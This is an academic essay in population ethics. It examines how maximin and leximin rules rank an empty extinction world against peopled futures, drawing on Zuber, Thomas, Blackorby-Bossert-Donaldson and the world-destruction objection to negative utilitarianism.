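The individual maximin ranking has so far left out future E, in which humanity goes extinct and no future people exist. E causes no trouble for total value, because a sum that starts at zero and adds nothing stays at zero. A minimum has no starting point of that kind. The minimum of a list is the member that no other member falls below, so a list without members has no minimum. Individual maximin therefore has no place for E until someone supplies a convention. (E is empty by stipulation, since its figures leave out everyone alive today. Whether real extinction would leave an empty world is a separate question.)

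| Lowest level assigned to E | Order of the five futures |
|---|---|
| Plus infinity | E, M, D, then F and H tied |
| The neutral level, 0 | M, E, D, then F and H tied |
| Minus infinity | M, D, then F and H tied, then E |
| None | M, D, then F and H tied, with E unranked |

The choice of convention moves only E. Leximin would again put F above H in every row.

### Plus infinity

Mathematicians usually define the minimum of an empty list as plus infinity. This preserves the rule that the minimum of two joined lists is the smaller of their two minimums. Joining an empty list to another list changes nothing, so the empty list's minimum must never be the smaller one, and only a value above every number guarantees this.

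There is also a moral argument for the convention. One reason to care about the worst-off person is that this person has the strongest complaint about how things turned out, and an empty world contains nobody with a complaint. The convention also extends a pattern that holds among worlds with people, where adding a person can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged but never raise it.

The drawback is that extinction ranks above M and every other world with people in it. Ten billion people at +80 would rank below E, and so would one person at +1,000. The argument from complaints doesn't support this ranking, because the person at +1,000 has no complaint either, unless having less than infinite well-being counts as one. If complaints start at the neutral level, the largest complaint is zero in both E and M, so the two futures rank equally. The arithmetical rule can't justify ranking E higher,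 because it is a bookkeeping device and not a claim about what is good.

### The neutral level

Setting E at 0 avoids that result. An empty world contains nothing good or bad for anyone, so the neutral level is a natural value for it. On this convention, a world with one good life ranks above an empty world, and a world with one bad life ranks below it. M ranks above extinction, and D and H rank below it, as they do under total value.

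The convention becomes hard to accept in the case of F. Total value ranks F first, but individual maximin ranks it below E because its lowest level is −90. The size of the miserable minority makes no difference. If 9,999,999,999 people were at +80 and one person were at −1, extinction would still rank higher. If that one person were at exactly 0, the world would tie with extinction. Leximin can break the tie in favour of the peopled world, but it still ranks extinction higher when the one person is at −1. Much of the moral objection to individual maximin comes from rankings like these.

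### Minus infinity

Someone who puts the survival of humanity before everything else might rank E last. *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber 2018) describes a rule, maximin with population priority, that would also do this if extended to an empty world. The rule always ranks a larger population above a smaller one and compares lowest levels only when the numbers are equal. Zuber doesn't recommend it, and uses it only to check that certain axioms are independent of one another.

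The drawback is that H, with ten billion people at −90, would rank above a world with no people, and so would a world with a single person at −1,000,000. A rule that starts from concern for the worst-off would then favour creating someone in agony over creating no one, and it is hard to see how that concern could support this. Giving priority to survival may be reasonable, but it is a separate value, and one could add it to individual maximin openly instead of building it into the minimum of an empty list.

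### No ranking

The remaining option is to accept that the minimum does not exist and leave E unranked. This rests on the view that never existing is not a position on anyone's scale of well-being. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, compares asking whether existence is better for a person than non-existence to asking whether the number two is redder than the sun. A number has no place on the scale of redness, not even at the bottom.

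Leaving E unranked avoids inventing a value for it, but it also prevents anyone from ranking M above extinction or H below it. Some people would accept only the first of these limits, because they think that a good life is not better than non-existence but that a terrible life is worse. On their view E ranks above D, F and H, and only the comparison with M stays open. That position is coherent, but its defenders need to explain why bad lives can be compared with non-existence when good lives cannot.

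### Dividing a fixed stock of resources

The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) consider the option of having no people in a simpler setting in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*. A planner with a fixed stock of a single resource decides how many people will exist, possibly none, and divides the stock equally among them. The model needs a consumption level for a population of zero, and they set it to 0, a choice they call arbitrary. They think it natural to allow that having nobody alive may be best when the stock is very low.

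The four conventions have different implications for this planner. With equal shares, everyone has the same level, so among options with people, individual maximin selects a population of one, who receives everything. The remaining choice is between one person and nobody. With E at plus infinity, the planner never creates anyone, however large the stock. With E at minus infinity, the planner always creates one person, even if the stock is so small that the person's life will be terrible. With E at the neutral level, the planner creates someone only if the stock is enough for a life worth living. With E unranked, the planner has no best option.

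Blackorby and colleagues prove that a plan that wastes nothing reflects a consistent ranking exactly when it meets one condition. If zero people is a best choice for some stock of resources, it must be the only best choice for every smaller stock. The condition holds whether the empty world is valued at plus infinity, the neutral level or minus infinity, so consistency alone doesn't decide among them. But only the neutral level yields an empty world when resources are very scarce and a peopled one when they are plentiful, which is what most people would expect of a sensible planner.

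### One person against ten billion

Maximin in its original form compares populations of the same size, so the empty world is the extreme case of a more general problem. Bossert (1990) extended maximin to populations of different sizes in *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size*. He combined standard conditions for fixed populations with an axiom about adding one person, and derived an ordering based on the lowest welfare level.

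As Zuber points out, this ordering ranks any population below a single person who is better off than its worst-off member. One person at +6 therefore ranks above M, with its ten billion people at +5. This would still hold if all but one of the ten billion were at +80. Subramanian (2023) calls a result of this kind the "despotism of the worst-off" in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two "Despotic" Conclusions in Population Ethics*. In Subramanian's version, either of two groups could be added to an existing population without affecting it. One group has many members, all with excellent lives except for one whose life is merely decent. The other is a single person slightly better off than the member with the decent life. Maximin favours adding the single person.

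A defender can reply that every theory in this area has some unwelcome result. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, illustrates this with three futures, a simplified form of a paradox due to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the crowded future, everyone has a poor life that is still worth living. In the small future, fewer people exist and everyone has an excellent life. The mixed future has the same excellent lives plus a vast number of extra people whose lives are worth living but poorer than those in the crowded future. Most people make three judgements about these futures that contradict one another. They rank the small future above the crowded one. They hesitate to call the mixed future worse than the small one, since it only adds lives worth living. They also hesitate to call the crowded future worse than the mixed one, since it is more equal and has higher total wellbeing.

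Bossert's ordering avoids the contradiction by ranking the small future first, the crowded future second and the mixed future last. It rejects the judgement that adding lives worth living does not make things worse. Arrhenius proves that no theory can satisfy all of a set of plausible conditions, so violating one of them does not by itself refute Bossert's ordering. But the violation is severe, because a single extra life worth living can outweigh any number of excellent ones. According to Zuber, a leximin counterpart that Arrhenius suggested has the same drawback.

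### Critical-level leximin

In *Leximin population ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) instead prefer a rule that uses a critical level, the well-being level at which adding a person makes a world-state neither better nor worse. To compare populations of different sizes, they add imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller population until the numbers match, then apply leximin.

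They derive the rule mainly from two principles. The first, independence of the utilities of the dead, requires that a choice not depend on how well people fared whose lives are already over. The second, Hammond equity, counts any change that affects only two people as an improvement if the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses but remains better off. It favours moving two people from −90 and +80 to −89 and −88, even though one gains 1 point and the other loses 168.

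Critical-level leximin avoids Bossert's bias towards small populations but is biased towards large ones. If the critical level is 0, it ranks ten billion and one people at +0.01 above ten billion people at +80. To equalize their sizes, it adds one imaginary person at 0 to the smaller population, whose lowest level is then 0, below the larger population's 0.01. One additional life can thus make a world of lives barely worth living rank above a world of excellent lives.

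The same method can rank E if the empty world is filled with ten billion imaginary people at the critical level. If that level is 0, the order is M, E, D, F, H, which is the leximin version of the neutral-level convention. If it is +10, E moves above M. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a positive critical level for a different rule, critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person is above or below that level. They want to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. In leximin, a positive critical level has the harsher effect of ranking extinction above any world in which even one person has a life worth living but below that level.

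Subramanian thinks that critical-level utilitarianism becomes maximin if its aversion to inequality is strong enough, and so leads to the despotism of the worst-off. This seems to be a mistake. In Subramanian's example, with no aversion to inequality, one person with an enormously high level counts for as much as 100,000 people just above the critical level. With a moderate aversion the figure is 11, and it approaches one as the aversion grows. At that limit, the theory just counts the people above the critical level, so it would add the large group in which one life is merely decent rather than the single person. The despotism is a problem for Bossert's ordering, which has no critical level of this kind.

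### Zuber's argument from limited sacrifice

Zuber agrees that Hammond equity is too strong as a starting point, and tries to derive maximin from weaker principles. He proposes two, and either is enough for his result.

The principle he calls limited sacrifice for the rich future concerns one badly off person and a group of better-off people who are all at the same level. For any gain to the worst-off person, there is some smaller loss that the others should be willing to bear, however many they are, as long as they don't end up below that person. The alternative, limited sacrifice for the long future, concerns one well-off person and many worse-off people. There is some loss that the well-off person should bear whenever enough of the others gain, even if each gains very little.

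Zuber adds further conditions. The ranking must not depend on which person has which level of well-being, and a world-state in which everyone is better off must rank higher. If a population divides into two groups and a change makes neither group's situation worse, the change must not make the whole population's situation worse. Very small differences in well-being must not cause jumps in the ranking. Zuber proves that, for populations of a fixed size, maximin is the only rule that meets these conditions together with either of the limited-sacrifice principles.

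The proof works by stringing small sacrifices together, and F and D show how. Take one of the million people in F who are at −90 and raise that person to −10. Pay for it by taking 0.00009 points from each of the 9.999 billion people at +80. The worst-off person gains 80 points and nobody else loses a noticeable amount, so this looks like the kind of sacrifice that the rich-future principle approves. Now do the same for the next person, and the next. After a million steps the better-off people have each lost 90 points, and everyone is at −10. That is D. If no single step makes things worse, D is at least as good as F. (If the permitted loss is smaller than 0.00009, one can imagine several copies of F and take more steps.)

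This is a better argument for ranking D above F than an appeal to Hammond equity, because a kind and moderate person might accept each step. Its weak point is the phrase "however many they are". The first step gives one person 80 points and takes a total of 899,910 points from the others, so someone who adds up well-being will reject it. The long-future principle has a similar flaw. It fixes how many people must gain before anyone knows how much they will gain, so the well-off person may have to make the same sacrifice for a million gains of a trillionth of a point each. Both principles sound modest because they limit what any one person gives up, but neither compares the total loss with the total gain. A reader who is sure that D is worse than F can take the proof as evidence that these principles are less acceptable than they sound.

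### Population weights and the empty world

For populations of different sizes, Zuber proposes a compromise. Let n be the number of people in a world-state and e the lowest well-being level among them. The value of the world-state is

e, if e ≤ 0

κₙ × e, if e > 0.

The weight κₙ is 1 for a single person and never decreases as the population grows, so a good minimum can count for more when more people share it. If κₙ is always 1, the rule is Bossert's. If κₙ equals n, M has a value of 50 billion, the same as its total. An intermediate option uses weights of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it. M is then worth just under 10, so one person has to be at about +10 to outrank it, rather than just above +5.

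The weights soften the despotism of the worst-off, but removing it creates another problem. Zuber proves that the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion exactly when the weights have an upper limit. A single sufficiently good life then outranks any number of people at +5, whereas if the weights are unlimited, enough people barely above neutral outrank any population with excellent lives. The weights also apply only above zero, so one person at −90 ranks equal with H, where ten billion people are at −90. Zuber concedes that this is probably not a good feature, and he works out a leximin version of the rule that corrects it.

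Two axioms lead from maximin to this formula. Under the critical-level axiom, every population has some well-being level, zero or higher, at which adding one person makes no difference to value. Under ratio-scale invariance, multiplying everyone's well-being by the same positive number never changes the ranking. This rescaling does not move the neutral level.

Zuber's world-states all contain at least one person, so his theorem does not apply to E. His axioms still suggest where E would rank, though Zuber does not claim this result. Suppose the critical-level axiom also holds for an empty world. Then there is some level a, zero or higher, such that a world with one person at a is as good as E. If every well-being level is doubled, E stays the same because it has no levels to double, so ratio-scale invariance implies that a world with one person at 2a is also as good as E. The two one-person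 worlds must then be equally good, which is possible only if a is 0, since a one-person world is better when that person's level is higher. E therefore has the same value as a world with one person at the neutral level.

The critical-level axiom alone rules out placing E at plus or minus infinity or leaving it unranked, because it requires some finite level at which a one-person world matches an empty one. Ratio-scale invariance then fixes that level at 0. Without ratio-scale invariance, the level might be +10, and E would rank above M. A person who believes that existence and non-existence cannot be compared will reject the critical-level axiom when it is applied to an empty world. The derivation gives that person no reason to change their mind, but it makes the neutral level the natural choice for anyone who already accepts Zuber's approach.

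### A chance of never existing

Rawls's veil of ignorance can't offer an independent way to place E, because the people behind it know that they exist. Thomas reformulates the veil to cover people who might not exist. On his version, the better of two distributions of well-being is the one that would be better for a single person with an equal chance of landing in each of its positions, which can include non-existence.

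Thomas then asks how valuable a prospect is to a person if it includes a chance that the person doesn't exist. He calls this the risky existential question. A maximiner's answer must fit Wald's rule, which Thomas calls Pessimism and considers completely implausible when the chances are known, as they are here. He also notes that different ways of extending the rule to non-existence yield different versions of maximin. Applying a few of them to the five futures shows how much they differ.

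The philosopher Gregory Kavka suggested counting non-existence as zero and giving the chooser an equal chance of being any person who exists in either of the two worlds being compared. Between M and E, the chooser might be any of M's ten billion people. The worst outcome is +5 in M and 0 in E, so M ranks higher, as it does under the neutral-level convention. But if M is compared with a future in which ten billion different people are at +80, the chooser has a 50 per cent chance of not existing in each world. The worst outcome is then 0 in both, so a pessimist has to rank them equal. Kavka intended his proposal for a chooser who maximises expected well-being, and it works much better for that purpose. Leximin also helps, because both worlds have the same number of zeros and the ranking then depends on the next-worst outcomes, +80 and +5.

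If non-existence is worse than any life, the pessimist treats every world that leaves out a possible person as a catastrophe, and M can again tie with the future at +80. If non-existence is better than any life, the worst outcome in a peopled world is always somebody's life, and E ranks first. This second view is the plus-infinity convention, which assumes that a chooser behind the veil would prefer never existing to any life.

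Two other answers leave the value of non-existence undefined. Strong non-comparativists hold that a prospect with a chance of non-existence cannot be compared with certain existence. Combined with the veil, their view allows comparisons only between worlds with the same expected population. M, D, F and H can therefore be compared with each other, since each has ten billion people, but not with E. Conditionalists judge a prospect by how good it would be for the person if they existed, and ignore the chance that they won't exist. Adding Pessimism to this view produces Bossert's ordering for worlds with people.

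Thomas tests these answers on small cases. In one, a woman in early pregnancy can take a vitamin. If she takes it, there is a 95 per cent chance that her child, Jill, will exist and have a very happy life. If she doesn't, the chance that Jill will exist is 95.01 per cent, but her life will be mediocre. Taking the vitamin seems obviously better for Jill to Thomas. Conditionalists can agree, but strong non-comparativists have to call the options incomparable, and a pessimist who counts non-existence as zero has to call them equal. In another case, someone can either incubate a frozen embryo or flip a coin to decide whether to incubate it, and Jill will have a happy life if she exists. Thomas and many others think the two options are equally good for Jill, which is also the conditionalist answer.

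Conditionalism therefore fits these cases best, though Thomas hesitates to accept it because, combined with the veil and expected well-being, it leads to a form of average utilitarianism. It does not help with E, the empty world. A conditionalist asks how good a prospect would be for Jill if she existed, and can ask this only if there is some chance that she will exist. In an empty world there is no chance that anyone will exist, so the conditionalist has nothing to evaluate.

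Thomas finds another position in the work of the philosopher John Broome, on which a world containing a good life can be better overall than an empty world without being better for the person who lives that life. Where E ranks then depends on how good life must be for a single inhabitant, whom Thomas calls Crusoe, to make his world better than an empty one. If any level above 0 is enough, the neutral-level convention follows. Someone who holds this view could consistently set a higher threshold, because the claim is about overall value, not about what is good for Crusoe. If the threshold is above +5, extinction ranks above M even though everyone in M has a life worth living.

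## Whether human extinction would leave nobody badly off

Future E is empty because its figures cover only future people. A real extinction would come after many people had already lived and would probably involve billions of deaths, and other creatures might survive it. Whether the outcome has a worst-off individual depends on which of these lives the ranking counts.

If every life counts, including those already lived, an outcome in which humanity goes extinct still has a worst-off person. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, treat each alternative as a complete history of the world and list the lifetime well-being of everyone who ever lives. People have already lived, so nobody can now choose a history in which that list is empty. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, therefore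 compares only worlds that share the actual past and differ in whether humanity goes extinct by some later date.

### People who have already lived

Suppose the worst life so far was at −95. If past lives count, that life is part of all five world-states. Nobody in the five futures is below −90, so the lowest level in every world-state is −95, and individual maximin ranks all five equally. Extinction ranks above an alternative only if the alternative would contain someone below −95.

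Extinction then no longer ranks above F, but M no longer ranks above H either. Ten billion people at −90 make no difference to the ranking, because somebody long dead was at −95. Zuber's population weights don't help, since they apply only when the lowest level is above zero. Ranking by total value avoids the problem, because past lives add the same amount to every future's total, so the order of the futures doesn't change.

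Counting past lives also does less to stop individual maximin from favoring extinction than the tie suggests. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, put the number of people who have ever lived at around 10¹¹. If the population stays near its present size for the next billion years, about 10¹⁷ more will follow. If past and future lives came from the same distribution, the chance that the worst life has already been lived would be about one in a million. (With only ten billion future people, it would be ten in eleven.) Future lives may be better on average, but that is weak evidence about how bad the worst one will be. Someone who applies individual maximin and counts the past should therefore still expect a long future to rank below extinction.

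Leximin can break the tie. M, D, F and H contain equally many people, so leximin still ranks them in that order when the same past is added to each. Extinction is harder to place because it has ten billion fewer people, but critical-level leximin can place it. Tarsney and Thomas note that this rule is separable, so the ranking of two worlds never depends on people who fare the same in both. Past people therefore don't affect the ranking, and extinction stays where it was when only future people counted, which is between M and D if the critical level is 0.

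A simpler extension of leximin lines up everyone in each world from worst off to best off and compares the lines place by place. Here the past does affect the result. Suppose the best past life was at +90 and others were spread out below it. The lines for M and for extinction are the same up to and including the last past person at or below +5. In the next place, M has one of its own people at +5 and extinction has a past person above +5, so extinction ranks higher. Extinction would also rank above a future with ten billion people at +80, because every newcomer below +90 moves better-off past people further down the line.

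Tarsney and Thomas find a similar result for a rule that Zuber devised with the economist Geir Asheim. The rule multiplies the worst-off person's level by a fraction β, the next person's by β², and so on, then adds the results. If a vast number of people already exist at 100, the rule ranks adding two people at 99 above adding the same two and a third at 99.9, although the third has a superb life and harms nobody. Tarsney and Thomas call a more extreme result of the same kind "crazy". Anyone who wants to combine leximin with counting the past has good reason to choose the critical-level version.

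### Leaving the past out

Many people will think that the dead should not affect the ranking, because nobody can do anything for the person at −95. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* attributes a related thought to Rawls, who held that we cannot benefit or harm earlier generations, though they can do both to us.

Tarsney and Thomas object to rules that count only the individuals whom present choices could still affect. People who follow such a rule no longer simply aim to make the world better, and they can end up in conflict even when they agree about everything. In one example, two average utilitarians rank worlds by average well-being, but each counts only the people in their own future. The first can create either a person with well-being 0, who will be dead before the second chooses, or a person with well-being −1, who will live afterwards. The second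 then adds either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

If the earlier one creates the person at 0, the later one ignores that life and adds the person at 6, so the average from the earlier standpoint is 3. If the earlier one creates the person at −1, the later one adds the three people at 5, and the average is 3.5. The earlier one therefore creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5.

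Individual maximin mostly avoids this problem, because removing a dead person from two lists never reverses the order of their minimums unless one list becomes empty. For example, a last survivor at +20 could leave a machine to incubate an embryo after her death, and the child's life would be at +5. While she is alive, the lowest level is +5 with the child and +20 without, so individual maximin ranks incubation as worse. Once she is dead, future-only counting compares a child at +5 with an empty world. If the empty world has a value of 0, the rule now ranks incubation as better, although both lives are the same as before.

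Critical-level leximin with a critical level of 0 favours the child at both times. Its ranking stays the same because Blackorby and colleagues based the rule on independence of the utilities of the dead. Someone who wants to ignore the past therefore does better to adopt a rule that makes the past irrelevant than to keep individual maximin and leave out the dead.

### People who die in the extinction

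Even if past people are left out, the extinction outcome still includes the people alive when the extinction begins. Suppose the worst life among them ends up at −60, and that without the catastrophe all of them would have had lives above +5. The lowest level is then −60 with extinction, +5 in M, −10 in D and −90 in F and H. Individual maximin therefore ranks extinction below D and above F, even without a convention about empty worlds.

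Death alone is unlikely to put anyone at −60, since these figures measure whole lives, and a good life cut short by a quick, painless death is still good overall. Reaching −60 would take severe suffering, perhaps years of famine and violence as society collapsed. If extinction were painless and everyone's life had been worth living until then, the lowest levels would belong to newborn babies, whose few hours of life might be worth about 0. Extinction would then rank between M and D. The convention of assigning an empty world the neutral level puts E in the same place, but here the ranking comes from actual lives.

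Humanity could go extinct without anyone being killed if a generation had no children. Its members would still count, and their lives might go worse than they expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conjecture by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that many of our projects and attachments presuppose that other people will come after us. If he is right, people who knew they were the last would find less to value in their own lives.

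The assumption that everyone alive would otherwise do well is generous. If one living person will end up at −70 whatever happens, M, D and extinction all tie at −70, and F and H rank below them. That person's life affects the ranking in the same way as the past life at −95.

The result also depends on what one compares extinction with. Mogensen discusses a parallel problem about death. If a bus kills a young woman, one could compare her death with an accident that she survives for a few painful weeks, but this would make her death look like a minor loss. He recommends comparing it with a case in which there is no accident, and he recommends a similar comparison for extinction. The choice matters under individual maximin. If the same catastrophe instead leaves a few survivors whose descendants live as people do in M, the two histories tie because the person at −60 appears in both, so whether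 the catastrophe kills everyone or nearly everyone makes no difference to the ranking.

### Animals that outlive humanity

Human extinction need not end sentient life. Mogensen gives the example of an engineered pandemic, which would be unlikely to wipe out animals distantly related to humans because pathogens spread less easily between genetically distant species. He makes a similar point about the philosopher R. N. Smart's 1958 argument that negative utilitarianism would approve of painlessly killing all human beings. Killing every human would end human suffering, but negative utilitarianism also counts the suffering of other animals.

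Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals and at least 10¹³ vertebrates are alive today. Suppose that the worst life among the animals that outlive us is at −40, and that nobody else in M or D is worse off than that. If the same animals would live the same lives alongside people, then M, D and extinction tie at −40. Extinction ranks differently from M only if the presence of people changes the worst animal life.

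Human survival could make the worst animal life better or worse. If farming in M leaves one animal at −50, individual maximin ranks extinction above M, even though every human in M has a life worth living. If people in M instead stop farming animals and help wild ones, raising the worst animal life to −20, individual maximin ranks M above extinction. Human extinction could also harm farmed animals, since many would starve in their sheds once nobody came to feed them.

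One response is to give animals less weight. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested that a mouse might count as a fiftieth of a person. This greatly reduces mice's contribution to total value but leaves the minimum unchanged, because an individual that counts for a fiftieth can still be at −40. Reducing animals' influence on individual maximin requires shrinking their levels instead. Dividing −40 by 50 gives −0.8, and M and extinction would then tie at that level, above D. Short-lived animals may have levels close to zero anyway. Tarsney and Thomas think the average for wild animals is probably near zero and may well be negative, but individual maximin depends on the worst life, for which they give no estimate.

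### AI systems that replace people

An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but AI systems that killed or displaced everyone might build a civilisation of their own. If those systems could flourish, much of the value that people hope for in the future might still exist. Some conclude that replacement by AI would be less of a loss, from an impartial point of view, than extinction by asteroid. Nobody has good evidence about whether an AI civilisation would contain as much well-being as a human one.

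Whether a world without humans is empty depends on what it takes for someone's well-being to count. According to Mogensen, many philosophers think an individual matters morally if and only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. On that view, a planet of active machines without such experiences is empty. Others think that consciousness alone is enough, or that having preferences is enough even without consciousness. On those views, the same planet might contain many individuals who matter.

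Suppose ten billion AI systems live at +80 after humans go extinct. If only future individuals count, the lowest level is +80, so individual maximin ranks this world above all five futures. This world also has the highest total value, at 800 billion against 799.83 billion for F. If one of the systems is instead at −91, the total falls by only 171, and the world still ranks first by total value. But individual maximin then ranks it last, below F and H, because its lowest level is −91.

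If the people the AI systems displaced also count, and the worst of their lives ended at −60, individual maximin ranks the replacement world below D even if no AI system suffers. Flourishing AI successors would raise total well-being, but they wouldn't change how badly the worst-off person fared. The argument that AI could carry value forward is therefore much stronger for someone who adds up well-being than for someone who looks at the worst-off individual.

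Digital minds also weaken the protection that past lives offer. Mogensen reports the view that they could be copied cheaply and could have kinds of mental life that biological creatures cannot. Some of their lives might be far better than any human life, and others far worse. Even if the worst past life is at −95, a digital mind could lower the minimum to −1,000.

Mogensen also imagines computer emulations of human minds, with psychologies much like ours, living on after the last biological human has died. Whether we say that humanity has survived makes no difference to individual maximin, which depends on who can fare well or badly and how they fare.

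### A forum exchange on Rawls and extinction

Several of these issues come up in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations*. The post describes English's 1977 proposal that Rawls's original position include people from different generations. It adds possible people to the bargainers and assumes that they prefer a sufficiently good life to not existing. The bargainers would then agree to make future generations as large as the difference principle allows.

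A commenter replied that the difference principle would endorse extinction unless one of three conditions holds:

- We can guarantee in some other way that no future life will be worse than non-existence.
- The process of extinction causes lives worse than any that would occur if humanity survived.
- Humanity's survival prevents worse lives in other populations, such as animals that outlive us, life that evolves again, or aliens.

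William D'Alessandro asked how the argument worked and doubted that a principle for laws and institutions applied to the question. The commenter replied that some future people will probably have bad lives, so extinction would mean fewer badly off people.

M satisfies the condition about guarantees, since all its people are at +5. But this rules out preferring extinction only if an empty world ranks no higher than a world of lives worth living. If an empty world has a value of plus infinity, individual maximin still ranks it above M. The condition about the process of extinction concerns the people who die. A death that leaves someone at −60 satisfies it when the alternative is D, but not when it is F. The condition about other populations covers animals and could also cover AI systems, which the commenter doesn't mention. For AI systems, it holds if people would have prevented the worst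 lives among them, and fails if people would have caused those lives.

The list omits past people. They add another exception under individual maximin, because the outcomes tie if some past life was worse than any future life, but the commenter can leave them out under critical-level leximin, where they make no difference. The explanation about fewer people near the bottom also fits leximin better than individual maximin, which ignores how many there are.

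### An extinction with no worst-off individual

Human extinction would leave no worst-off individual only if every sentient animal on Earth died too and no sentient life evolved again. Any AI systems left running would have to be incapable of well-being, and there would have to be no aliens who count. Tarsney and Thomas cite estimates that the universe is more than 150 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so any aliens are probably beyond our influence. One could exclude those aliens for the same reason as the dead, since nothing we do affects them.

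Even then, the list is empty only if it covers just the time after the last death. People alive when the choice is made are harder to exclude than past people or distant aliens, because the choice affects them. They include anyone who decides to end all life, if that decider's own well-being counts.

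## The objection that individual maximin favours destroying the world

If an empty world counts as neutral, individual maximin ranks extinction above every future in which even one person has a life not worth living. Anyone who could end all life painlessly would then seem to have a duty to do so. This is a version of the world destruction objection, which holds that a theory is mistaken if it would approve of ending all life. Philosophers first raised it against theories that give priority to suffering.

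### From Hedenius to Ord

*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces the objection to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils. Three years later, Smart gave an English version in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replying to Karl Popper's suggestion that utilitarians replace the aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If nobody used it, the people now alive would certainly suffer to some extent before dying of other causes. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, so a ruler who wanted only to minimise suffering would have a duty to use it.

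Smart expected everyone to find this wicked. An ordinary utilitarian can explain why, since many of the lives destroyed would have contained happiness, but a negative utilitarian gives happiness no weight. Popper had listed two other principles, tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny, which a ruler who blows up the world might seem to violate. Smart answered that those principles rest on further reasons, such as the misery that tyranny causes in the long run, and that once the weapon had gone off there would be no future in which tyranny could cause misery.

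Ord repeated the objection in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), which he wrote for friends in the effective altruism movement. He wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violent means, because this would involve little suffering compared with everyday life. According to Ord, Popper accepted that this conclusion follows if minimising suffering is the criterion of right action, but said he had meant the principle only as a rule of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* disputes this reading because Popper also wrote that the fight against suffering "must be considered a duty". Both sides agree that Popper was not a negative utilitarian.

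Knutsson (2016) criticised Ord's essay for making strong claims without directing readers to published work that challenges them. Knutsson (2019) points out that the objection concerns the act of killing everyone, so it is more specific than the complaint that negative utilitarianism gives suffering too much weight. A theory might rank an empty world too high without implying that anyone should kill, and the replies available to individual maximin depend on distinguishing these two faults.

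### Four premises

Applied to individual maximin, the objection has four premises:

1. Extinction leaves an empty world.
2. Individual maximin ranks an empty world above any world that contains a life below the neutral level.
3. Anyone who can bring about the better of two outcomes ought to do so.
4. Ending the world would be wrong.

Suppose individual maximin ranks outcomes correctly, and someone who has Smart's weapon knows the future will otherwise be F, with its million people at −90. The first three premises then imply that this person ought to use the weapon, but the fourth implies that they ought not to. The critic keeps all four and concludes that individual maximin is mistaken, so a defender has to reject at least one of the premises.

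Extinction leaves an empty world only if no animals or AI systems with well-being survive it and the people who die in it don't count. The ranking in the second premise follows if an empty world's value is the neutral level or plus infinity, but not if its value is minus infinity or it has no value. The examples below use the neutral level unless otherwise noted.

Almost any realistic future contains a life below that level. Knutsson, who argues that life on Earth is terrible overall, reports two experts' ratings of the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. One rated chickens raised for meat 3 and the other −8, but they rated caged laying hens −8 and −7. Negative utilitarians and their critics disagree about the average, but the objection to individual maximin requires only one life below that level. It could be a caged hen's if animals count, or the short life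 of a child who suffers severely if they don't.

Individual maximin faces this objection because it lets the single worst-off person decide everything. Asheim and Zuber, in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, call this a "tyranny of non-aggregation". They describe a choice between this kind of dictatorship and another, in which a large enough number of better-off people decide everything.

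### Elimination and Paradise with Suffering

Knutsson describes two cases that critics have used against negative utilitarianism. In Elimination, someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. In Paradise with Suffering, the world has become a paradise but would still contain some suffering, possibly mild and brief, and someone can kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly. Negative utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases, because it minimises total suffering.

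Individual maximin and negative utilitarianism give different answers in Elimination if the future is M, in which ten billion people live at +5. Negative utilitarianism still favours the killing, because these lives presumably include some illness and grief, but individual maximin does not, because the lowest level in M is above 0. If the future is F, both favour the killing.

The two theories also disagree about Paradise with Suffering. Suppose everyone in the paradise would be at +80 except one person, whose brief toothache lowers the level of their whole life to +79. The lowest level is then still far above an empty world, so individual maximin rules out killing everyone. But if one person's life as a whole would be at −1, individual maximin favours killing everyone, however many others there are and however happy they are.

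Whether individual maximin favours killing everyone also depends on when the worst-off person lives and suffers. If the person at −1 has not yet been born, killing everyone now prevents that life. If they are alive and the worst is still to come, a painless death might leave their life above 0. But if they have already been through the worst and their life so far is at −10, good years ahead could raise the whole life to −1. Killing them would fix their level at −10, so it is worse under individual maximin. Smart observed that for a negative utilitarian a painless murder benefits the victim, who escapes all future toothache, whereas under individual maximin it harms anyone whose remaining years would have been good.

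This protection comes from measuring whole lives. The philosopher Joseph Mendola, mentioned by the Center for Reducing Suffering, proposed that we improve "the worst-off moment of phenomenal experience in the world". This is also a maximin rule, but it applies to moments rather than whole lives. If an empty world counts as 0 and a toothache as less than 0, a maximin rule for moments would favour destroying the paradise because of the toothache.

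Applying individual maximin to whole lives also protects it against Ord's other examples. He imagines a utopia that must give up nearly all its joys to spare one inhabitant a pinprick, leaving everyone with muzak and potatoes. Some forms of negative utilitarianism require this, but individual maximin forbids it because everyone ends up worse off, including the person spared the pinprick. Ord remarks in passing that all supporters of maximin have moved to leximin, which at least breaks ties. Moving to leximin doesn't answer the world-destruction objection, because critical-level leximin with a critical level of 0 also ranks an empty world above a paradise with one person at −1.

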